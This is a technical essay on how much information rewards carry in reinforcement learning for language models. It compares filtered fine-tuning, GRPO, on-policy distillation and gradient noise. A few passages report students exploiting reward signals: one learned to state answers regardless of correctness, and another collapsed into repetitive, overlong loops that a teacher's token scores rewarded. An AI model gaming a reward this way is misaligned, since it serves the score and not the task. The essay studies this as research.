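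Counting updates makes reinforcement learning look somewhat more efficient than it is, because each update can average over a lot of text. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) used 1,024 prompts per iteration with four rollouts each, at up to 4,096 tokens per rollout. Ten such iterations can use up to 168 million tokens. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the starting point, since pretraining begins from random weights and reinforcement learning from a capable model. The essay itself notes that a model can improve quickly without any reward. When developers sharply cut the learning rate (the size of each weight change) late in pretraining, the loss drops within hundreds or thousands of updates.

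Ten iterations of that size produce 40,960 pass-or-fail scores, which contain at most 5 kilobytes of information, so we still have to explain why so little would be enough.

### What the bits are about

The essay argues that most of what text teaches is irrelevant to any particular task. Next-token prediction corrects the model on everything in a text, and success at one task improves only as a by-product. The reward in reinforcement learning depends only on the task. By Beirami's measure, a ten-thousand-token demonstration may hold only 1 bit about how to succeed. If its tokens carry 1 bit each on average, the other 9,999 bits only identify which of many successful texts this one is. The weight changes those bits cause are noise for someone who cares only about the task.

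Patel mostly stresses how few bits a reward provides, but concedes that those bits are very valuable. Pretraining teaches a model what the internet looks like, which is only indirectly relevant to doing useful work. Even when a text explains how to do a task, it lacks the train of thought that would show a model how to correct its own mistakes or use its own, rather unhuman, mix of skills.

Morris and colleagues' signal-separation hypothesis is that features linked to the reward accumulate over many rollouts while the rest cancel out, which could let training pick out the valuable part.

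Suppose a model checks its result in half of its rollouts and, independently, opens half of them with the word "First". Rollouts with a check pass 75% of the time and those without one pass 25% of the time, whatever the opening word. With a baseline of 0.5, a pass has an advantage of +0.5 and a failure has an advantage of −0.5. If each habit is a single choice with probability 0.5, every rollout moves each habit's logit up or down by 0.25. The average change is +0.125 for checking and zero for the opening word.

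We can't distinguish the two from one rollout. Over 100 rollouts from the same weights, the changes for checking add up to about 12.5, while those for the opening word add up to about 2.5, positive or negative at random. Over 10,000 rollouts, the totals are about 1,250 and 25.

A human demonstration that checks its result and opens with "First" raises the logits for both habits by 0.5, without showing which one matters. More demonstrations help only if their authors have different habits. If 90% of people open with "First", the average push toward that word is +0.4 no matter how many examples the developer collects, and it stops only when the model also opens that way 90% of the time.

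Morris and colleagues proposed the hypothesis to explain why reinforcement learning could succeed with as few as 13 trainable parameters while supervised fine-tuning did much worse. They caution that their fine-tuning examples did not come from the model itself, and that training on its own outputs might give different results. Their experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the training text's source.

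### Fine-tuning a model on its own successes

The essay's main evidence seems to fill this gap. A developer can let a model write its own answers, keep those that pass, and run supervised fine-tuning on them. (Papers call this rejection-sampling fine-tuning, RAFT or STaR, depending on the details.) The text then comes from the model, and every token has a loss. The essay reports that this does worse than reinforcement learning, although by a naive count of bits per token it should do better by orders of magnitude. It argues that since the data are the same, the difference must come from the objective, and that the gradients for incidental tokens outweigh the signal about success.

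However, on the first update the two gradients differ only by a factor, as *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* proved. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, give a short derivation. Let π(y) be the probability of rollout y, C the set of correct rollouts for a prompt, and p the pass rate, which is the sum of π(y) over C. Then

gradient of log p = (gradient of p) / p

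= Σ over C of [π(y) × gradient of log π(y)] / p

= average of [gradient of log π(y)] over correct rollouts

The first two lines use the same rule for the gradient of a logarithm as the policy gradient. The third follows because π(y)/p is how often y appears among the correct rollouts. This third line is the gradient of next-token prediction on the model's own correct rollouts, and the first is the policy gradient divided by the pass rate. *RL2ML* (2026) and *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) build on the same identity.

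So the loss on every token adds no information about the task. In the example above, 75% of the successful rollouts check their result and 50% open with "First". Filtered fine-tuning therefore moves the logit for checking by +0.25 on average and the logit for "First" by 0. These are the policy gradient's average updates, +0.125 and 0, divided by the pass rate of 0.5. The updates to the opening word cancel here too, because the filter has already applied the reward.

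If filtered fine-tuning performs worse than policy-gradient training, the cause must be something other than the per-token loss. Filtered fine-tuning discards failures, may weight prompts differently, and usually keeps training on the same samples after the weights have changed.

Discarding failures costs less than one might expect. Without a reward, the average update over all rollouts is zero, so

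p × (average gradient over successes) + (1 − p) × (average gradient over failures) = 0

and the two averages point in exactly opposite directions. Making failures less likely moves the weights, on average, the same way as making successes more likely. This helps explain why Zhu and colleagues could train on wrong answers alone and come close to GRPO.

Over many updates with limited samples, the two kinds of training do diverge. Reinforcing a few successes can lower the probability of other correct answers that the model did not sample. Zhu and colleagues found that training only on correct answers raised single-attempt accuracy but reduced the chance of at least one success in many attempts, because the outputs became less varied. Training only on wrong answers raised the chance of at least one success at every number of attempts up to 256.

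How much each prompt counts depends on how the developer assembles the data. Keeping every success weights each prompt by its pass rate p, which cancels the division by p and leads back to plain policy gradient, apart from a constant. The division remains if the developer keeps the same number of successes for each prompt. The table gives the factor by which each method multiplies the gradient of a prompt's pass rate. The last two columns use the formulas in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*.

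| Pass rate | Every success kept | GRPO | Equal number of successes per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer one column over another. On a single prompt, the gradients all point in the same direction, and a sufficiently flexible model would reach the same optimum under each, answering every prompt correctly. In practice, the choice seems to matter. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* uses the weighting in the last column and takes fresh rollouts for every update. After 1,000 updates on about 50,000 mathematics problems, models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters matched or beat GRPO on all four main benchmarks. The practical version also subtracts a baseline, so it makes some use of failures, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that averaging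 over successes is an inferior objective.

### Two experiments that seem to disagree

Xiong and colleagues compared filtered fine-tuning with GRPO, drawing new rollouts from the current model at each iteration. Their best version of filtered fine-tuning corrected for changes in the model since it generated the samples, and limited how far each batch could move the model. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this version averaged 56.1% on three mathematics benchmarks, against 56.3% for GRPO. Without the correction and the limit, filtered fine-tuning averaged 52.3%. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the best version averaged 27.6%, against 28.4% for GRPO.

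Filtered fine-tuning learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed down after about 100 iterations and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to training only on successes, which quickly made the model's outputs less varied, so it explored fewer ways of solving a problem.

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, found a much larger gap. The task was to apply a series of filters and transformations to a range of integers and answer with a single number. Both methods trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same sets of at most 100 prompts. Filtered fine-tuning used 192 rollouts per prompt, all from the untrained model, while GRPO drew fresh rollouts for each of its 300 updates. Chaudhry tried nine fine-tuning settings on each set of prompts but only one GRPO recipe, and this should have favoured fine-tuning.

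On prompts of mixed difficulty, GRPO scored 78.8% and filtered fine-tuning scored 69.6%, only slightly above the untrained model's 67.3%. On easy prompts, GRPO scored 8.4 points higher than fine-tuning, although it processed only 12 million training tokens and fine-tuning processed 47 million. Fine-tuning used more tokens because it trained on the same successes repeatedly, yet on these prompts the fine-tuned model scored slightly below the untrained one.

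To measure how much of the gap came from old samples, Chaudhry ran three rounds of filtered fine-tuning, each with rollouts from the latest model, on prompts that the base model solved only some of the time. This recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points by which GRPO led on those prompts, or about 30%. That share is rough, because repeating an evaluation on another machine could change a score by up to 2.3 points. The remaining 70% covers everything else that differed, including the use of failures, a higher learning rate, more rollouts and GRPO renewing its samples 300 times instead of three.

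Prompt weighting probably contributed too. Hard prompts made up about a third of the mixed set's prompts but only 595 of its 7,961 examples, because Chaudhry kept every success. Most of GRPO's improvement on mixed prompts was on hard problems, where it scored 58% and the fine-tuned models scored between 23% and 30%.

The two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. Xiong and colleagues had about 860,000 problems to draw on, for example. But together they suggest that filtered fine-tuning does nearly as well as GRPO when its samples are fresh and much worse when they are old, and the derivation gives a reason to expect this. Once the weights have changed, a fixed set of old rollouts is like any other text from outside the model. The updates on its incidental tokens no longer average to zero, and with repeated passes the model learns the wording of those particular answers.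 The essay's explanation may well be right in that situation, but it doesn't describe a general difference between a loss on every token and a single reward.

### What a reward can add to text: the parity task

A small task in which one can follow the whole process gives better support for the essay's main idea. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to compute the parity of a string of bits. Each bit is +1 or −1, and the parity is the product of all of them. Some training texts are long and give the running product after every bit, while the others give only the final answer. Each step of a long text is easy because it multiplies the previous result by one bit. Computing the parity of 50 bits in a single step is very hard, and researchers believe that neural networks would need exponentially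 many examples to learn it.

When 25% of the texts were long, next-token prediction taught the model to write correct long answers, and it wrote them 25% of the time. The rest of the time it gave a short answer, which was a guess. Its sampled answers were therefore right in

25% × 1 + 75% × 0.5 = 62.5%

of cases. But under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, accuracy stayed at 50% even after millions of sequences.

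The reason lies in the second token. A long text always starts with the first input bit. A short text starts with the parity, which to the model looks like a coin toss and so equals the first bit half the time. If a fraction q of the texts are long, then q + (1 − q)/2 of all texts start with the first bit. After it, the probabilities are

continue: 2q / (1 + q)

stop: (1 − q) / (1 + q)

and continuing is the more probable choice only if q is greater than 1/3. At 25% the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, so the model copies the first bit and stops. The experiments showed the same threshold.

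A reward for correct answers favors long answers, because all of them pass and only half of the short ones do. If a fraction q of the model's answers are long, their share among the successes is 2q/(1 + q). One round of filtered fine-tuning therefore raises the share of long answers from 25% to 40%, which is past the threshold. The odds of a long answer double with each round, so a model that starts at 1% needs only six rounds to pass the threshold. In the experiments with 25% long texts, greedy accuracy rose from chance to 100% after training on a tiny fraction of the number of sequences used for next-token prediction.

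The model had already learned to multiply bits from the long texts, and the reward taught it only that long answers work better for it. The training texts could not have shown this, because their short answers are always right too. Only the model's own attempts show that it can carry out the long method and not the short one. This is close to Patel's point about a model's own mix of skills.

Filtered fine-tuning, plain policy gradient and GRPO behaved similarly on this task, as expected from their shared gradient. But filtered fine-tuning needed more samples per round and became unstable when the model sampled very randomly and the reward depended only on the final answer.

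Better data could have had the same effect, since prediction alone solved the task when 75% of the texts were long. The reward is useful here because it identifies the better texts without anyone having to label them. A similar pattern appeared outside the toy task, in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on school mathematics with the reasoning removed from 95% of the examples. Reinforcement learning quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model trained on examples with all the reasoning intact.

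### Where a few bits are not enough

All of this depends on a base model that sometimes succeeds. Tsilivis and colleagues also trained models to multiply seven-digit numbers, with worked calculations in only 10% of the texts. Prediction never taught the models to carry out the calculation, and reinforcement learning could not make up for that. Davis and Recht argue more generally that no refinement of policy gradient will help if neither the base model nor the developer can produce correct answers. According to the essay, reinforcement learning should work where the necessary change is small, but learning a language from scratch would take far too many bits.

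Chaudhry's base model was well within this limit. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, it solved 98% of them at least once. The GRPO models solved about 96%, which is not clearly different, but they were much more likely to succeed on any one attempt.

The reward also has to measure the right thing, because training reinforces whatever goes with a high score. In one run, Chaudhry rewarded every finished output that stated an explicit final answer, right or wrong. The model learned to state one 99% of the time, but its greedy accuracy fell from 67.3% to 63.7%. With random rewards, accuracy fell to 47.7%. A reward for correct answers raised it to 78.7% with the same prompts and number of rollouts. Each result comes from a single run.

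Even a correct reward measures only what it checks. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a model that always repeats one valid output gets the same average reward as a model that spreads its probability over all valid outputs. A clear proof and a barely readable one both score 1 if the checking program accepts them. A developer who also wants clarity or variety has to get information about those qualities from text or from a reward that measures more than success.

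## The case that sparse feedback is a choice of reward design

A reward can measure more than final success, and it can be given more than once per rollout. When Schulman's estimate of a constant number of bits per episode circulated in the autumn of 2025, the AI researcher Susan Zhang replied that this limit comes from giving the finished output a single pass or fail and is not basic to reinforcement learning. With rewards at intermediate steps or at every token, the information could grow with the length of the rollout.

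### The limit with a score on every token

The proof of the one-bit limit needs only one change to show this. Suppose a rollout τ has T tokens, and token t receives a reward R(t) that can take A(t) different values. As before, the rollout itself reveals nothing about S, the thing to be learned, so everything new in the update g comes from the rewards:

I(g; S) ≤ H(R(1), …, R(T) | τ) ≤ log₂ A(1) + … + log₂ A(T)

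If a grader marks each of T tokens pass or fail, the feedback can carry up to T bits instead of one. Some tasks reach this limit. For example, if a model guesses a string of 1,000 fair coin flips and the grader marks each guess, the marks reveal the whole string, which is 1,000 bits.

The training algorithm also has to keep the rewards separate. Lu (2025), in *Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning?*, summarises an analysis by Yingru Li. In that analysis, summing all the rewards into one advantage restores the low limit on information, while computing a separate advantage for each step raises that limit to the entropy of the rewards.

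A high limit does not guarantee a useful signal. If a developer adds 0.1 to the reward of every token, a rollout of a thousand tokens has a thousand scores, but they are all known in advance and carry zero bits. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a similar example to argue that filling in sparse rewards need not make it easier to work out which actions mattered. A developer who wants more information per token therefore needs a source for it, such as a text or another model. Sparse rewards are also not always a handicap. In a theoretical result summarised by the research institute IAIFI, feedback at the end of an episode is as efficient as feedback at every step for some problems and exponentially worse for others.

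### Prediction as a reward for every token

Next-token prediction has such a source, and one can write it as reinforcement learning with a score at every position. Wu and colleagues derive the reward of 1/p, mentioned earlier, from the gradient of log p(x), where x is the token that the text supplies. This equals the gradient of p(x) divided by p(x). Summing over every token a in the vocabulary, with an indicator that removes all of them except x, and using the rule for the gradient of a logarithm once more gives

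gradient of log p(x) = Σₐ p(a) × (1[a = x] / p(a)) × gradient of log p(a)

The sum is an average over tokens sampled from the model, so this is a policy gradient for one-token rollouts. The reward is 1/p(a) if the sampled token matches the text and 0 otherwise, and no gradient flows through the reward.

In the three-token example, if the text continues with the third token, the reward for sampling it is 10. This cancels the pass rate of 0.1 that shrank the average update in the one-token task:

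0.1 × 10 × (−0.7, −0.2, +0.9) = (−0.7, −0.2, +0.9)

which is the ordinary prediction update. An algorithm that really sampled would make an update ten times this size in a tenth of cases and none in the rest. Prediction can make the average update every time, because the developer knows from the text which token earns the reward and does not have to wait for the model to find it.

If cross-entropy is one reward among many, developers can try others. Wu and colleagues raised 1/p to the power (1 − p)^β, where β = 0 gives cross-entropy. At p = 0.5, the reward is 2 with β = 0, about 2.3 with β = −0.25, and about 1.6 with β = 0.5. They pretrained models on 500 billion tokens with such rewards and then applied reinforcement learning. The larger reward, which concentrates probability on the observed token, prepared the models for reinforcement learning better than the smaller one, although one might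 expect a model with more varied outputs to explore better.

Dense scoring against a document works only while the model follows the text. Once the model has written a few tokens of its own, the document's next token may no longer be a sensible continuation. Two methods extend dense scoring to tokens the model writes itself. One uses a document to score a thought, and the other uses a second model to score every token.

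### Scoring a thought by what it helps to predict

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, let a model think before it predicts. At a chosen position in a document, the model writes several short chains of thought. For each one, the training program measures the log-probability of the token that actually comes next, given the preceding text and the thought. From this it subtracts the log-probability that a slowly updated copy of the model assigns to the same token without any thought. The difference is the reward:

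r = log p(next token | text, thought) − log p_copy(next token | text)

Suppose the copy gives the next token a probability of 0.1. A thought that raises this to 0.4 gets a reward of log 4, or 1.39, and one that lowers it to 0.05 gets −0.69. The program compares the thoughts much as GRPO does. With only these two, the advantages are +2.08 and −2.08, and the policy gradient changes the probabilities of the thoughts' own tokens. RLP has no term that trains the prediction directly.

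The reward, averaged over the tokens that might follow in real text, equals the amount by which the thought reduces cross-entropy. It needs no answer key, and it is larger for a very helpful thought than for a slightly helpful one. An earlier method, RPT, gave only a pass or a fail for matching the text.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues call this reward dense because it is available at every position in a document. It is less dense over the tokens the model writes, because all the tokens in a thought share one score. Their experiments also used only one random position per document, so a billion tokens of text produced far fewer than a billion rewards.

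Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared RLP with ordinary prediction on the same text, starting from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small pretrained model. RLP raised the model's average on mathematics and science benchmarks from 30.3 to 36.0, while prediction raised it to 30.9. Most of the difference came from science, where RLP scored 39.7 and prediction 32.0. In mathematics the two were a point apart. After the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, RLP's overall lead shrank to 2.6 points. Writing thoughts takes extra computation, so comparing the methods on equal amounts of text favours RLP, but they report that RLP also beat prediction trained on 35 times as much data, which equalised the computation.

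### On-policy distillation, step by step

In on-policy distillation, the student generates text and the teacher scores it, which reverses their roles in ordinary distillation. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, published a month after *LoRA Without Regret*, describes the procedure in four steps.

1. The student samples a rollout, and the program records the log-probability of each token.
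2. The teacher processes the same rollout and computes the log-probability that it would have given each token after the same preceding tokens. This takes a single pass, because the tokens already exist.
3. The program subtracts the student's log-probability from the teacher's. The result is the token's advantage: A(t) = log p_teacher(y(t)) − log p_student(y(t)).
4. The policy gradient updates the student, with a separate advantage for every token.

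A token's advantage A is positive when the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does, and negative when the teacher assigns it a lower one. The average of −A over the student's samples is the reverse KL divergence, which measures how far apart the two distributions are and is zero only when they match.

Take a student with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and a teacher with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the student samples the first token, the advantage is log(0.5/0.7), or −0.34, and the logits change by (−0.10, +0.07, +0.03). Averaged over all three tokens the student might sample, the change is

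(−0.18, +0.10, +0.08)

Training on the teacher's full distribution would have given (−0.2, +0.1, +0.1), so the two kinds of distillation nearly agree here. They differ much more when the student gives very low probability to a token that the teacher gives high probability. Suppose there are only two tokens, the teacher gives each a probability of 0.5, and the student gives the second one 0.001. Ordinary distillation would raise the second logit by 0.499. On-policy distillation would raise it by only about 0.007 on average, because the student hardly ever samples that token.

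*Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the teacher can strengthen continuations to which the student already assigns non-negligible probability but can hardly introduce new ones in a single step. This is one reason to first fine-tune the student on text generated by the teacher, as Thinking Machines did in most of its experiments.

One of its examples is a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student model treated it as arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher's scores were lowest at the tokens that began the misleading phrases. The wrong final answer received hardly any penalty because the preceding reasoning made it entirely predictable. GRPO would have given all these tokens the same advantage.

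### Copying a model back into its own starting point

To measure the benefit of the extra scores, Thinking Machines first trained Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning on DeepMath, a collection of mathematics problems. It then distilled the resulting model, as the teacher, into a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B-Base, using the same LoRA size. The student could certainly match the teacher, since the same base model had just reached that level.

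Distillation recovered the AIME score in fewer than 10 updates, while reinforcement learning took 70 to reach it. Thinking Machines estimates that, overall, distillation needs 7 to 10 times fewer updates and 50 to 100 times less computation.

The smaller factor reflects how much each update accomplishes. During reinforcement learning, the model tries variations on its current strategies, finds by luck the ones that work, and passes through many intermediate strategies before reaching its final one. Distillation trains the model toward that final strategy from the start, with a score for every token.

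The rest of the saving, a further factor of roughly 5 to 14, comes from using less compute per update. A teacher can score the beginning of a solution, so the student can train on short rollouts. When only the final answer is rewarded, an unfinished solution earns nothing, so training has to use rollouts about as long as those in the evaluation. Distillation also worked with much smaller batches because its gradients were less noisy.

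In a second experiment, Thinking Machines distilled on a single problem, finding the limit of an expression, with 256 rollouts in each of 20 updates. The student came close to the teacher's AIME score. Under the bound for problems with a single right answer, pass-or-fail rewards on those 5,120 rollouts could have carried at most about 12 bits. The teacher's probabilities also carry information about how it sets up, checks and continues a calculation, which is useful on other problems too.

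The Qwen team had already reported that on-policy distillation took much less compute than reinforcement learning on a production model. Both methods started from a fine-tuned student that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning reached 67.6% after 17,920 GPU hours, and on-policy distillation reached 74.4% after 1,800. This comparison is less controlled because the teacher did not come from that reinforcement learning run, and a better teacher can lead to a better student however dense the scores are.

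When Thinking Machines tried to reproduce the result, it raised a student from 60% to 70% on the same test in about 150 updates. It estimated that supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's text would need 9 times as much computation for the same gain, or 30 times as much counting the computation used to write the text. The estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates a trend from 400,000 prompts to 2 million. But fine-tuning also has a target for every token, so density alone cannot explain a gap of this size. The student's rollouts contain its own mistakes, which the teacher's text mostly lacks.

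Those rollouts may not have to be fresh. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) sampled rollouts only once, from the initial student, and found that this could match or beat the usual procedure. Old samples did much more harm in Chaudhry's experiment, where models trained on their own successes. A teacher's probabilities probably remain a reasonable target even on an old rollout.

### Someone has to find the strategy first

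The controlled test compares the compute needed to discover a strategy with the compute needed to copy it. If the reinforcement learning run uses 100 units and distillation uses one or two more, the first distilled model takes 101 or 102 units in total, and the saving starts with the second. Thinking Machines likewise says that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute for search and that distillation is a shortcut to what the search found.

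Copying another model can still be valuable. According to the essay *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens*, the developers of GLM-5 and DeepSeek v4 trained separate expert models and then used on-policy distillation to combine their abilities in a single model. But a laboratory that already has the best model in some field has no better model to copy.

Self-distillation doesn't need a stronger model, because the teacher is the student itself with a correct solution added to its prompt. Somebody still has to supply the solution, and the student has to be able to use it. Armandpour and colleagues found that a summary of the solution was much better guidance than the full text for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but slightly worse for a 0.6-billion-parameter one.

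Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, found no sign that distillation lets the student solve problems it could not solve before. They distilled two teachers into a 1.5-billion-parameter student and sampled 256 answers to each problem from three years of AIME. With one teacher, the success rate rose on 90.6% of the problems the student could already solve, and with the other on 84.4%. Whenever only a distilled student seemed to have solved a problem, they gave the original student 768 more attempts and checked the solutions by hand. After that, no problem remained that only a distilled student could solve.

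Both teachers were trained with reinforcement learning from the same initial model as the student, so they may have had few new solutions to teach it. A teacher trained from a different initial model might have more, but the student would learn them slowly, for the reason shown in the earlier example with a probability of 0.001.

On-policy distillation gives every token a score, but those scores can make the student worse as well as better. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) took a model that had improved through reinforcement learning and trained it with its own earlier version as the teacher. The student lost almost exactly what it had gained. A 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family lowered the student to the same level, even though that teacher performed slightly better than the student.

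### Resemblance is not success

The reason becomes clear when one writes both methods in the same form. Armandpour and colleagues show that for outcome rewards and for teacher scores alike, the average change in the logit of token v is proportional to

p(v) × (f(v) − average of f)

where p is the student's probability and the average runs over the tokens it might sample. For an outcome reward, f(v) is the chance that the rollout succeeds if it continues with v. For on-policy distillation, f(v) is the log-ratio between teacher and student.

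Suppose the three tokens in the example are equally successful ways of starting a sentence. The outcome reward then gives an average change of zero, as it did for the opening word "First". The teacher still gives (−0.18, +0.10, +0.08), because its probabilities for these tokens differ from the student's. Armandpour and colleagues' examples of such differences include a preference for "four" over "4".

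The teacher's scores settle much faster than pass-or-fail rewards, but the target they settle on may not lead to success. To find out how good that target is, Armandpour and colleagues estimated the ideal update directly. They sampled continuations from different tokens until they knew roughly how often each token led to a right answer, which took 45,000 to 200,000 rollouts per question. They then compared the direction of this update with the teacher's, using a measure that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

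Across two small students and two question-answering tests, the average was between 0.03 and 0.06 on rollouts that ended in a wrong answer, and at most about 0.01 on rollouts that ended in a right one. These very low figures probably understate the teacher's quality, because at many positions the choice of token barely affects success, and the estimated ideal direction there is mostly noise. But they are consistent with the idea that most of the benefit comes from a small share of the scores.

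*Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) reports that distillation from a teacher with extra post-training worked even when that teacher could solve none of the training problems. A teacher trained by the same recipe as the student did not help, even when it could solve all of them. The paper proposes that the student learns where to be confident and where to be uncertain. If so, most of the bits in the teacher's scores are about a general way of working rather than the specific problem.

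*Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford student project by Gernitis, found that rewarding resemblance to a teacher improved accuracy less than rewarding correct answers in one experiment. Gernitis trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics for 100 updates with different rewards and otherwise identical settings. Accuracy rose from 37.5% to about 52% with a single reward for the final answer, but only to about 43% with teacher scores on every token.

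The teachers were very different, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the controlled test by Thinking Machines. Gernitis used a larger model as the teacher, and its solutions averaged about 3,200 tokens, while the student had to stop at 1,536. The student learned to write longer answers and ran into the limit. The experiment is small, with 16 rollouts per update and 100 test problems, though the gap appeared at every LoRA size he tried.

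### Long rollouts and mismatched teachers

A teacher's score for a token depends on everything the student has written before it, so the teacher's probabilities become less useful as the student strays from what the teacher would write. Li and colleagues measured this by cutting long student rollouts at various points and letting the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher after 16,000.

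Training showed the same pattern. Rollouts of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens gave the best results, while runs with 10,000 or 15,000 tokens became unstable late in training, despite having more scored tokens. In the longest runs, the student became erratic first at the ends of its rollouts and then progressively earlier in them.

The student's mistakes add to the problem. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that when the student was heading for a wrong answer, the teacher became markedly less able to complete a solution as the student's text grew longer. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) explains why. After a wrong step, the teacher divides its probability between correcting the error and continuing consistently from it, and the probability it gives to continuing rewards the student for persisting in the error. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) trained capable students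 only on problems they currently failed. The students came to resemble the teacher more closely on those problems, but their accuracy on new ones declined.

This seems to conflict with Armandpour and colleagues' finding that teachers give better guidance on wrong rollouts than on right ones. Both can be true, because a failing rollout leaves more to correct, at least near its beginning, and most rollouts in that study were short. As a compromise, *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* scores the whole rollout when the student succeeds and only the first part when the student fails.

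The worst failures involve repetition. Once a text starts repeating itself, language models, including the teacher, tend to predict more repetition. The student's and teacher's predictions then agree on almost every token, so the scores don't push the student out of the loop. Cui and colleagues reproduced such a collapse with Qwen3-4B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student. After training, 99.4% of the student's answers hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. Of the teacher's answers, 2.1% hit the limit and none were severely repetitive.

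The student had learned what the teacher's scores rewarded. Even before training, the teacher had given its highest advantages to the student's overlong, repetitive answers. A teacher can assign high probability to each next word of a loop without ever starting such a loop itself. Thinking Machines had called this kind of reward "unhackable", meaning that a close match to the teacher always corresponds to behaviour to which the teacher assigns high probability, but that is true only token by token. When Cui and colleagues left out rollouts that had hit the length limit, average accuracy rose by 3 points and the collapse became milder.

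A stronger teacher does not guarantee that the student will improve. Li and colleagues distilled two teachers into the same 1.5-billion-parameter student. The student closed more than 80% of the gap to the first teacher, a version of itself improved by reinforcement learning, but did not improve at all with the second, which had 7 billion parameters and scored slightly higher. Yet when averaged over whole rollouts, the two teachers' scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally well. The second teacher's scores therefore contained information about success, but the token-by-token updates could not use it. Li and colleagues suspect that the updates at different tokens partly cancelled out, but they have not tested this.

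### What one generated token can stand for

A developer who reports a billion tokens of reinforcement learning could mean any of the methods in the table. The table is based on assumed lengths of 10,000 tokens for rollouts and, for RLP, 500 tokens for thoughts.

| Source of the reward | Scores per billion generated tokens | What a score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Check of the final answer | 100,000 | whether the rollout succeeded |
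| RLP | 2 million | how much a thought helps to predict one token of text |
| On-policy distillation | 1 billion | how much more probable the teacher finds a token than the student does |

Reward models that grade each step of a solution would fall between the first and last rows. So Zhang was right that giving one score per rollout is a choice, and the thousandfold gap in Schulman's estimate applies to one reward design. But the rows are not a ranking, because the scores measure different things and only the score in the first row measures success directly.

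Advantages vary greatly between tokens even within the last row. In *Scaling Reasoning Efficiently via Relaxed On-Policy Distillation*, Ko, Abdali and colleagues (2026) found that most tokens receive an advantage close to zero, while a few receive very large negative ones that can dominate the update and suppress plausible lines of reasoning. They controlled which tokens the teacher's scores affect and how strongly, which let them use up to 12 times fewer samples than other recent methods.

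## How noisy each gradient is

The calculations so far have mostly concerned average updates. A training run only estimates this average from a batch of samples, and the error depends on which samples are in the batch. Another way to compare the two methods is therefore by how many samples each must average before an update points in roughly the right direction.

### Noise scale and critical batch size

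Let g be the gradient from one sample, G the average gradient over all possible samples, and V the variance of g, meaning its average squared distance from G. The gradient noise scale is

ν = V / |G|²

At a noise scale of 100, the random part of a single-sample gradient is typically ten times as long as the part that all samples share. Averaging B independent samples leaves G unchanged and divides the variance by B. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, use this to approximate the cosine of the angle between a batch's gradient and the true one. For a method whose average gradient is correct, it is

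cosine ≈ 1 / √(1 + ν/B)

A batch of size ν gives a gradient about 45 degrees from G. A batch a hundredth of that size gives one about 84 degrees from G, so the update is almost entirely noise. Training can still make progress with such batches because the noise points in a different direction each time, while G changes slowly.

Small batches cost many updates and large ones cost many samples. Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI worked out the trade-off in 2018. Suppose training takes steps of size ε on a loss that curves by the same amount h in every direction. One update then lowers the loss, on average, by

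ε|G|² − ½ε²h|G|²(1 + ν/B)

The first term is the gain from moving along G. The second is what curvature takes back, and noise makes it larger. The best step size is 1/(h(1 + ν/B)), which lowers the loss by

(|G|² / 2h) × 1/(1 + ν/B)

While B is far below ν, doubling the batch almost doubles the progress per update, so a run reaches the same loss with about half the updates and hardly any extra samples. At B = ν, an update makes half the progress it would with a noiseless gradient, and further doubling helps less and less. The critical batch size is the batch size at which diminishing returns set in. In this simple model it equals the noise scale, and a run at that size needs twice as many samples as a run with very small batches. The model assumes plain gradient descent, equal curvature in all directions and a step size tuned separately for each batch size. Language model training violates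 at least the first two assumptions, and the measurements below show how much that matters.

### One rewarded token and one predicted token

For tasks that are one token long, one can work out the noise scale exactly at the logits. Take the earlier task with a single right token, pass rate p and no baseline. The update is v (the right token minus the predicted probabilities) with probability p and zero otherwise, so the average update is pv and the average squared length is p|v|². The variance is the second minus the square of the first, so

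ν = (p|v|² − p²|v|²) / (p²|v|²) = (1 − p) / p

The noise scale is 1 at a pass rate of 50%, 9 at 10%, and 99 at 1%. The vector v cancels, so the noise scale does not depend on the vocabulary size or the probabilities of the wrong tokens.

Next-token prediction on the same task has a noise scale of zero, because every sample contains the right token and therefore gives the same update. All the noise in the reinforcement learning version comes from the model having to find the answer by chance.

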